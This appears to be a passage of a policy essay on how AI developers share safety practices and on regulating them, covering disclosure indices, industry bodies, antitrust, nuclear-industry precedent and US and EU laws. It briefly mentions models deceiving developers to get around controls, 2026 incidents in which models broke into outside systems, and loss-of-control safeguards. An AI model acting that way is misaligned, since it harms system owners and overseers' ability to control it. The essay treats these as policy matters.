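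| Policy | What flows, and to whom | What a lagging developer can do with it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Methods and test results, from each developer to everyone | Copy a safeguard that worked elsewhere | Developers publish more, but outsiders still can't repeat the tests |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Accounts of what went wrong, from the affected developer to its rivals | Search its own records for the same fault | The same fault causes further incidents after the report |
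| Shared tests | Tasks and scoring rules, among developers and evaluators | See where its models do worse under equal conditions | Scores improve, but incidents are as common as before |
| Public rankings | A comparison, from graders to customers, staff and the press | Find its weakest areas | Companies improve their paperwork and little else |
| Industry bodies | Confidential details, among members | Get advice too sensitive to publish | Members hold back, or the companies that most need help stay outside |

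Incident reports can work quickly. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and nobody first had to agree on the best way to test a model. A developer may have no incidents to report only because nobody looked, so whoever runs a reporting scheme should also ask how each developer searches for them.

Rankings and reputation also give developers some incentive to adopt the practices they learn about. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies, he says, nearly always became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz points out that candidates might name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false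 idea of what recruits want.

### What developers disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure fell sharply in 2025, but its method also changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they publish the results of their risk tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the average score as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The next table, drawn from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), shows how the three editions differ.

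| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Where the information came from | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Original 100 | 10 | Public sources | 37 |
| 2024 | Original 100 | 14 | Reports from the companies, which could add new information | 58 |
| 2025 | Rewritten 100 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; researchers gathered the rest | 40.69 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for reports, which they used to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the 17-point fall doesn't measure how much less any given company disclosed.

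But some of the decline is probably real. All the companies faced the same new indicators, yet Google lost 6 points and Anthropic 5, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators alone are unlikely to explain why Meta lost about five times as many points as Google. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, also withheld its training compute in 2025 after disclosing it in 2024.

The details matter more than the average for learning between firms. A lagging developer that wants to copy a safeguard needs to know how well it worked and against which attacks. Wan and colleagues found that developers often publish risk tests with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. It is unknown whether developers are sharing more or less about incidents, because 2025 was the first year with a separate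 group of indicators on monitoring after release.

Poor disclosure increases the losses from variety. In the earlier invented example, if missing details meant developers took 12 years instead of six to adopt the best practice, variety would break even after 16 years instead of eight.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 (xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney) to 95 (IBM). The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest.

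### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. They wanted it to advance safety research, develop tests and build a public library of solutions, according to their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (Google). Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and flaws in their models.

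Lagging developers get only part of this. Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists the original conditions of membership, which include developing frontier models and showing a strong commitment to safety. A company that does neither can read what the Forum publishes but can't take part in the confidential exchange. The members that Wan and colleagues scored did not include xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

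Members may say less about an unpatched flaw if a careless rival is listening, which is a reason to keep the group small. The Forum could keep the details of an attack private until members have fixed the flaw, then publish the general lesson for everyone else.

The five members in the 2025 transparency index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an outstanding one. If so, a ranking may bring the worst performers up to the middle without giving anyone a reason to go further.

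### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, which suggests it was not yet operating.

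Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from unnamed people. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives that provisional name and describes three proposed tasks:

- setting standards for testing models before release
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors

The three companies are the only known participants. They have not settled in public what the body could do to a member that broke its rules, or how it would treat companies that didn't join.

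Their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and has powers that a private club lacks. US brokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

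The companies may write their own rules before the body exists. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik's account of a White House statement, says that the six signatories of the September accord promised to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. If their standards differ, the body could later compare how they worked, but it would also have to persuade six companies to change rules they had just adopted.

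### Antitrust law

Competitors that meet to discuss safety could also use the meeting to restrain competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

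Exchanging test results or accounts of incidents is an easier case than agreeing to stop work. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that a court could see a coordinated pause as a restriction on output, one of the classic offences under the Act. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of progress.)

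Standard setting has a long legal history, and about 600 private organisations set standards in the United States. In *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, Hovenkamp (2026) expects courts to accept a reasonable standard-setting process. He is much more sceptical of a bare agreement to slow innovation, because companies would choose the amount of innovation that maximised their profits.

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even in ways that courts would allow. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only ones already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. The evidence for this is weak, since both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

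The government could reduce the uncertainty without exempting everything developers do together. Felstead proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission restore their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A 2015 law already protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks, and Congress could extend that protection to information about dangers from AI. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats.

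In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is most reasonable if the exemption would cover limits on production. An exemption for only incidents, flaws and test results would give companies little room to restrict competition and would still protect most of the exchanges in the table above.

### Rules that suit the leaders

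Leading developers might write standards that their rivals can't meet. Hovenkamp describes how, in the *Allied Tube* case, makers of steel electrical conduit organised votes within a fire-safety association to reject plastic conduit regardless of its merits. The association later reversed its decision under the threat of antitrust action, and plastic conduit is now common.

An AI standard could have a similar effect. If the planned body required every developer to stop users from removing safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could comply, but Mistral and DeepSeek could not for their open models. The rule might be justified for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but for a small translation model it would mostly protect the closed developers from competition.

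The cost of complying with safety laws can also exclude rivals. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, made this objection to laws that Amodei proposed. A $5 million audit, for example, would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 5 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

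Commercial interest doesn't make a safety concern false. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says that many of the companies' views are sincere and notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can remove their safeguards.

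The remedy is to control how the body makes decisions. It could give seats to open developers and independent researchers, publish its reasons and let excluded companies appeal. US courts offer some protection, but Hovenkamp notes that a challenger has to show discrimination or a clearly unreasonable process. The risk of exclusion comes mainly from standards and certificates. A shared record of incidents can't keep a competitor off the market, although leading companies could still leave out their most embarrassing cases.

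### Nuclear operators after 1979

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at its manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power, but the warning didn't reach the operators of other plants. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

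The companies that ran US reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its teams of about 20 people, some from other power companies, visit each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. They watch the staff at work, write up weaknesses and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also collects reports of unusual events, works out which ones matter elsewhere and sends recommendations to every plant. On the next visit, the team checks whether the plant has acted on them, a step that has no equivalent among AI developers.

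In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO put pressure on companies. INPO kept the ratings from the public but revealed them to the companies' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the other executives. The title refers to the fact that another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all the companies.

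Reactor owners also had a financial stake in each other's safety. After a serious accident at one reactor, US law can require the owners of all the others to help pay the damages, and in 1988 Congress raised the maximum to $63 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer required its customers to belong to INPO and considered INPO's ratings when it set premiums, so a poor rating cost a company money even without an accident.

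Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's senior management directly, and the chief executive left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO depended on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar point about AI. He argues that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

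US plants improved after 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. These shutdowns are a useful measure of safety because each one follows a disturbance to normal operation, and they are common enough to count.

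These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every company with a reactor joined, so there is no comparison group, and the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. Later gains also had other causes. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that selling reactors to independent companies and bringing them under fewer owners was associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance.

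The system also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 warning incident, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The industry had circulated warnings about this kind of corrosion for years, so unwillingness to act was a bigger problem at the plant than lack of information.

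AI developers would find INPO's methods harder to use. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost no customers by helping one another, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same buyers. The nuclear companies also had a regulator and shared liability for accidents before INPO existed. An AI body that copied INPO's inspections without a regulator or shared liability would rely mainly on embarrassing developers into improving.

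### When sharing ends a search too early

Developers that see one another's results can all give up on a good method after the same run of bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though none of them knows it is better. Each starts with a random opinion of the new method and uses whichever method looks better. They then revise their opinions using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

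If everyone in the group wrongly concludes that the new method is worse, nobody uses it any more, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. Zollman found that groups agreed faster but settled on the worse method more often when every scientist saw all the results than when each saw only two neighbours' results. Slower communication kept some scientists testing the new method for longer.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Five developers have an old filter that stops half of all attacks and a new one that actually stops 60 per cent. Each developer first tests the new filter on four attacks, then drops it if it stopped fewer than half the attacks in the results that developer has seen.

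If the developers keep their results private, each has an 18 per cent chance of dropping the better filter. The chance that all five drop it is 0.18⁵, or about 0.02 per cent, so at least one will almost certainly keep testing it. If they pool their 20 results, they all make the same decision. Each developer's chance of dropping the better filter then falls to 13 per cent, but the chance that all five drop it rises to 13 per cent as well.

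Zollman gives a medical example in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that didn't reveal the species responsible. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

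The effect holds only in a narrow range of cases. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with many different settings. Limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. In other cases, sharing everything was faster and about as reliable. In the filter example, if each developer tests 40 attacks instead of four, the chance that pooling makes all five drop the better filter falls from 13 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

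Automated safety tests usually fall outside that range, because a developer can run them thousands of times. The danger is greater for safeguards that developers can judge only by rare events in real use, because there are few companies and little data. Even there, secrecy is a poor solution, since it would also hide faults that rivals need to fix at once. Zollman found that scientists who hold firmly to their initial opinions can preserve variety without restricting communication, although a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take too long to agree. An industry body could do the same by publishing every result and paying a few teams to keep testing methods that most developers have dropped.

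## Requiring the same minimum of every developer

Good results published by a rival won't persuade a developer to adopt a safeguard it already knows about but doesn't want to pay for. A government can require the safeguard of every developer, so that none loses customers by being the only one to adopt it. But a badly chosen requirement makes the whole industry repeat the same mistake, and an expensive requirement can drive small developers out of the market.

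### Choices in designing a standard

A minimum standard sets a level that every covered developer must meet and may exceed. Writing one involves at least six choices, and the best option for each depends on why developers differ.

| Choice | If the gap is mostly inefficiency | If the gap is mostly search |
|---|---|---|
| Which practices? | Any that already work at some developers or in another industry | Only those that developers need whatever method they use |
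| Which developers? | All whose models could seriously harm outsiders | Those whose mistakes would do most harm, so that others can experiment |
| A minimum or one uniform method? | A uniform method, if one is clearly best | A minimum that leaves room for other methods |
| A result or a procedure? | A procedure with a good record, since it is easy to check | A result, since developers can reach it in different ways |
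| Who checks? | An inspector with a checklist | An expert who can judge an unfamiliar method |
| When does the rule change? | Rarely, so that developers can plan | On a fixed date, soon enough to use what developers have learned |

A minimum standard could require a result, such as a filter that blocks at least 95 per cent of a tester's attacks, or a procedure, such as having two people approve every change to the filter. Requiring results leaves developers more freedom, but somebody has to be able to measure them. A tester can attack a filter thousands of times, but nobody can measure a yearly chance of disaster that way. A single developer would need 99 years without a failure to rule out even a 3 per cent chance. A regulator that demanded a yearly risk below 1 per cent would therefore receive a calculation it couldn't check.

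A standard for the rarest harms has to rely on procedures or on tests that stand in for the real danger. But a developer can follow a procedure without becoming any safer.

How often a rule is revised matters most when the rule names a method. If better methods turn up at random times and developers can't switch until the next revision, they wait on average half the time between revisions, which is six months for yearly revisions and two and a half years for revisions every five years. If the rule requires a result instead, developers can switch without waiting for a revision, as long as the new method passes the same test.

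### When a minimum makes people better off

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) studies markets in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers don't. Suppose three developers sell products that cost $75, $35 and $15 to supply and are worth $100, $60 and $20 to a buyer. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average value of whatever is on sale. With all three on sale, the price is $60, which doesn't cover the best developer's costs, so that developer leaves. The price falls to $40, and the other two stay. Together, buyers and sellers gain $25 from the middle product and $5 from the worst, or $30 in all.

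A minimum standard that excludes the worst product raises the average to $80 and brings the best developer back. The total gain rises to $50. But if buyers could see quality, all three products would sell and the gain would be $55. Disclosure would do better than the standard in this example, provided buyers could understand what developers disclosed.

Leland found that standards help most when buyers are sensitive to quality and place little value on poor versions, extra quality is cheap, and price has little effect on demand. He also warned that an industry setting its own standard has a reason to set it too high, because a high standard reduces the number of sellers and so raises prices. This is another reason to watch who controls the standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning.

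Uri Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, found that a minimum standard can help even when buyers can judge quality perfectly. In his model, two firms each pay to develop a product, choosing its quality, and then compete on price. They choose very different qualities because similar products would start a price war. A standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more similar and lowers prices relative to quality.

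A simple version shows how narrow the useful range can be. A buyer gains θq − p from a product of quality q at price p, where θ is how much the buyer cares about quality. Buyers' values of θ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developing quality q costs q²/2, and serving an extra buyer costs nothing. If one firm offers quality H and the other a lower quality L, the lower-quality firm charges (H − L)/(4H − L) per unit of quality and the higher-quality firm charges twice that.

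| Minimum standard | Worse product's quality | Better product's quality | Better product's price per unit of quality | Share of buyers who purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.253 | 0.43 | 79% |
| 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.255 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 0.09 | 0.090 | 0.262 | 0.36 | 82% |
| 0.10 | Firm leaves | 0.250 | 0.50 | 50% |

Buyers do better under a standard of 0.09 than under none. But at 0.10 the worse firm can't recover its development cost, so it leaves the market, and the remaining firm charges a monopoly price that half of all buyers refuse to pay.

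The benefit also depends on how firms compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Tommaso Valletti (2000) found that even a mild standard lowers total welfare if firms compete by choosing how much to sell instead of what to charge. AI developers partly do this, because a shortage of chips limits how many customers they can serve. Ronnen's result is therefore a weak basis for regulating AI.

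Harm to outsiders is a better argument for a common minimum, and all three economists leave it out. In the earlier invented example, safeguards that cost $100 million a year prevented $400 million of expected harm, but the developer saved money by going without them. Requiring them would produce a net gain of $300 million a year, even though customers would notice no difference. This argument supports standards for safeguards that protect strangers, but not a minimum level of capability, because customers can judge for themselves whether a chatbot is good enough.

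### Small developers and immature methods

Much of the work of complying with a rule costs about the same for a company of any size. Like the $5 million audit in the earlier example, it takes a far larger share of a small developer's revenue, and the smallest developers might reasonably give up.

Exempting small companies solves this, but it also exempts any small company with a dangerous model. A regulator could instead base a developer's duties on what its model can do, and pay for the tests when the developer is small. This would cost public money, but far less than a serious accident. It would also let new companies keep entering the field, and their entry has been the best evidence that AI developers are engaged in useful search.

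Requiring an immature method can do lasting damage. Developers stop looking for alternatives once the law requires a particular method, and they all end up with that method's flaws. An equivalence clause can reduce the damage by letting a developer use a different method if it can show that the alternative works at least as well. The developer should have to supply the evidence, or the clause becomes an excuse for doing less. It is too early to require either of two methods if nobody can yet test whether they are equally good.

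### Rules in force and on the way

The main rules differ in what they make equal across developers.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duty | Start | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
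| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration and faster incident reports | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
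| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside evaluation and a board committee | September 2026 | None |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't specify how strict the approach must be, so a developer could comply while setting a danger threshold that none of its models would ever reach.

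SB 53 does set a common minimum for explaining changes to safety frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in 2025 without clearly explaining why in public, and the same changes would now require a published justification.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reports that an earlier version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

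New York's law is close to California's because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it that way. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks as identical. The wording differs slightly, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office can write further rules without new legislation.

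Illinois adds an audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine whether the developer complies with the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must hand over unredacted documents, as Wilson Sonsini notes, and can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the auditor mainly checks whether a developer kept its own promises, so a company that promised little could pass easily while a more careful one that promised a lot could fail.

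California passed two more laws in September 2026 that affect who does the checking. SB 813 began as a plan for private bodies chosen by the state to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 as a plan for a public register of AI auditors.

The EU specifies more of what safety practice must include. Providers of the most advanced models must address the risks that a model could help cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, escape human control, assist cyberattacks, manipulate people harmfully or endanger their fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They can show compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer still writes its own framework but has less freedom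 over what it contains.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's penalty for a single violation.

Enforcement in Europe has begun with formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, although Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests, about safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers that the Commission has not named. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

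*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It also summarises an open letter urging the European Council, which brings together the leaders of the EU's member states, to ensure full enforcement. The signatories wanted enforcement to go beyond requests for information to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used.

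The White House accord has no legal force, and Duball found no announced way of enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, four of the five developers with the lowest safety scores, did not sign it.

All of these rules leave developers to write their own frameworks or controls, so all could preserve much of the gap. The three state laws are the most likely to do so. If the eight developers that Stelling and colleagues name as having no framework each published one as weak as Cohere's, which scored 8 per cent, all 20 developers would have a framework. The median score would still be 10.5 per cent, the same as when those eight counted as zero.

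### The case of Mistral

Mistral came last in the July 2026 safety ranking although it is based in the EU. The Future of Life Institute noted the contrast with Europe's lead in regulation and advised Mistral to publish a full safety framework. Mistral's ranking alone doesn't show that the AI Act is ineffective.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone. The duties had applied since 2025 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and Mistral had signed the Code of Practice. So the ranking shows that one company did very little in public under a legal duty that nobody could yet enforce.

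Mistral may have done more in private. The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, and a ranking based on public evidence could miss a framework that was kept confidential. In addition, the duty to manage severe risks applies only to the most advanced models, and a developer whose models fell below that level would have far fewer obligations.

Signing the Code predicts little about a developer's practice. Meta refused to sign but ranks fourth and has published a framework. X, xAI's social media platform, signed only the chapter on safety and security, yet xAI ranks seventh and got an F for current harms.

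A ranking that uses evidence from after August 2026 will be a better test of the Act. If enforcement works, Mistral should improve more in areas the Act covers, such as risk assessment, than in areas it does not cover, such as the public positions of the company's leaders. Equal improvement everywhere would suggest another cause, such as embarrassment at ranking last.

### How long a threshold protects

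In the text of SB 53, California legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law therefore applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its main duties for developers whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers with equally powerful models must report incidents and publish basic facts about those models, but only the large developers face the law's $1 million civil penalty, and the smaller ones face no civil penalty under the law for failing to comply.

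A revenue threshold responds slowly to growth. A developer whose revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not face the main duties until January 2028.

Compute thresholds weaken because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. If the compute needed halves every h months, and the first model with some capability used C operations, a newer model can match it with fewer than T operations after

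h × log₂(C / T) months.

The table uses h = 7, the value implied by Mertens and colleagues' estimate of shared progress. It compares California's threshold with the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

| Operations used by the first model | Months until a match falls below 10^26 | Months until a match falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 7 | 30 |
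| 5 × 10^26 | 16 | 40 |
| 10^27 | 23 | 47 |

Real developers have been much quicker than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 5 × 10^26 operations, and its estimate for DeepSeek's V3.2 is 4.2 × 10^24. Their capability scores are nearly equal, at 147.4 and 146.5. Under the formula, matching Grok 4 with so little compute should have taken four years, but DeepSeek did it in about five months. xAI probably used compute inefficiently on Grok 4, and DeepSeek may have had help from other companies' models. Even so, California's threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not V3.2, which was below it by a factor of more than 20. V3.2 was also below the EU's threshold.

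By the same estimates, GPT-5 used less than 10^26 operations, so the leading model of August 2025 might itself have fallen outside California's rule.

The lag between the frontier and developers outside the rule is therefore the best guide to how long such a rule protects. Open models were about six months behind in early 2026, and Chinese developers may need about nine months to reach the current frontier. Until developers outside the rule catch up, anyone who wants the newest capability has to get it from a company with legal duties. After that, they can download a similar model from a company that may have no such duties.

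Half a year is still useful because software companies can repair the flaws that a new model finds before everyone has such a model, and evaluators can learn what to test for in later models. But California's procedure for updating the threshold is too slow to extend the protection. A state department must review the definitions by 1 January each year, starting in 2027, and can only recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators foresaw the problem and wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day need a separate law.

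A definition based on capability would cover models like V3.2, but it would leave a developer unsure of its duties until it had trained and tested the model. Under SB 53, the department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify, and a compute threshold fits both criteria better. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using a low compute threshold to decide who must run a short set of tests, and the results to decide who owes the heavier duties. Most small developers would then pay only for the tests.

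A state's law can cover a developer that the state has little power over. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models people there can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But Illinois would struggle to audit a company in Hangzhou, and nobody can recall an open model once its weights are released.

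### Four practices, decided

The table applies all this to four practices that differ in how mature they are and in what developers could still learn from variety.

| Practice | Choice for now | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Require | Audited developers turn out to have as many serious faults as others |
| Incident reporting | Require, including near misses | Developers search their records less because of the duty |
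| Quantified risk tolerance | Require disclosure only | Independent teams reach similar estimates of the same model's risk |
| Safeguards against loss of control | Leave the method open | One safeguard works on several developers' models in outside tests |

Banks and nuclear operators have used internal auditors for decades, so the problem is getting AI developers to adopt them too. Requiring internal audits would not end any useful experiments, because an auditor can check any technical method. Stelling and colleagues add that when one developer commits to a practice, others find it harder to call that practice impractical.

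The rule should require auditors who don't answer to the teams they check, who can see all test records, and who report to the board. It should let the auditors choose their methods and let a small developer hire an outsider for the role. None of the three state laws requires this outright. They require a developer to describe its internal governance, and the audit under the Illinois law happens only once a year. If outsiders later find as many serious faults at developers with good internal audit as at those without, the duty is only producing paperwork, and a regulator should reduce it to a disclosure requirement.

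**Incident reporting.** Reporting incidents has an unusually clear benefit for other developers. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to find three break-ins of its own within three days. Existing laws would provide little of this benefit. Under California's definition, an incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 hurt nobody, so most would probably not have qualified.

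California and New York also keep the reports confidential and publish anonymous totals once a year, which doesn't help a rival that has the same fault now. A better rule would cover any case where a model enters a real outside system without permission. It would require the developer to search for similar cases and the state to send other developers a technical warning within days. New York's 72-hour deadline would suit this better than California's 15 days.

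Developers that report an incident promptly should not pay a penalty for the incident itself. Otherwise, those that search hardest for incidents will pay the most. The regulator could tell whether the reporting duty was discouraging searches by tracking how many records each developer searches. If that number fell, the regulator would need to change the terms of the duty.

A developer needs no new science to state in numbers how much risk it would accept, yet no developer scored above 25 per cent for defining such a tolerance. Showing that a model's risk stays below that tolerance is much harder, so a legal limit would reward whoever produced the most convenient estimate.

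Disclosure avoids this. Each developer would publish the probability and severity of harm it will accept and how it estimates them, or state that it has no such number. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. They add that publishing a number lets outsiders see if the developer later weakens it. Requiring a limit would become reasonable if several independent teams assessed the same model and their estimates agreed to within, say, a factor of three. A regulator could start funding such comparisons now.

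Even the best developer scored poorly on safeguards against loss of control, so there is little for anyone to copy. Requiring today's best method could commit every developer to something that doesn't work, and they could all fail together. Variety in these safeguards is worth protecting, though the choice is uncomfortable because the harm could be irreversible.

A government could let developers choose their own safeguards and still limit what the most capable models are allowed to do, for example by restricting their access to outside networks, until their developers have evidence that the safeguards work. The most useful evidence would come from recreating incidents like those of 2026 and testing the same safeguard on models from at least three developers. If the safeguard stopped most of the attacks, even when the models had information about it, a regulator could require that level of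 protection and let developers find better ways to reach it.
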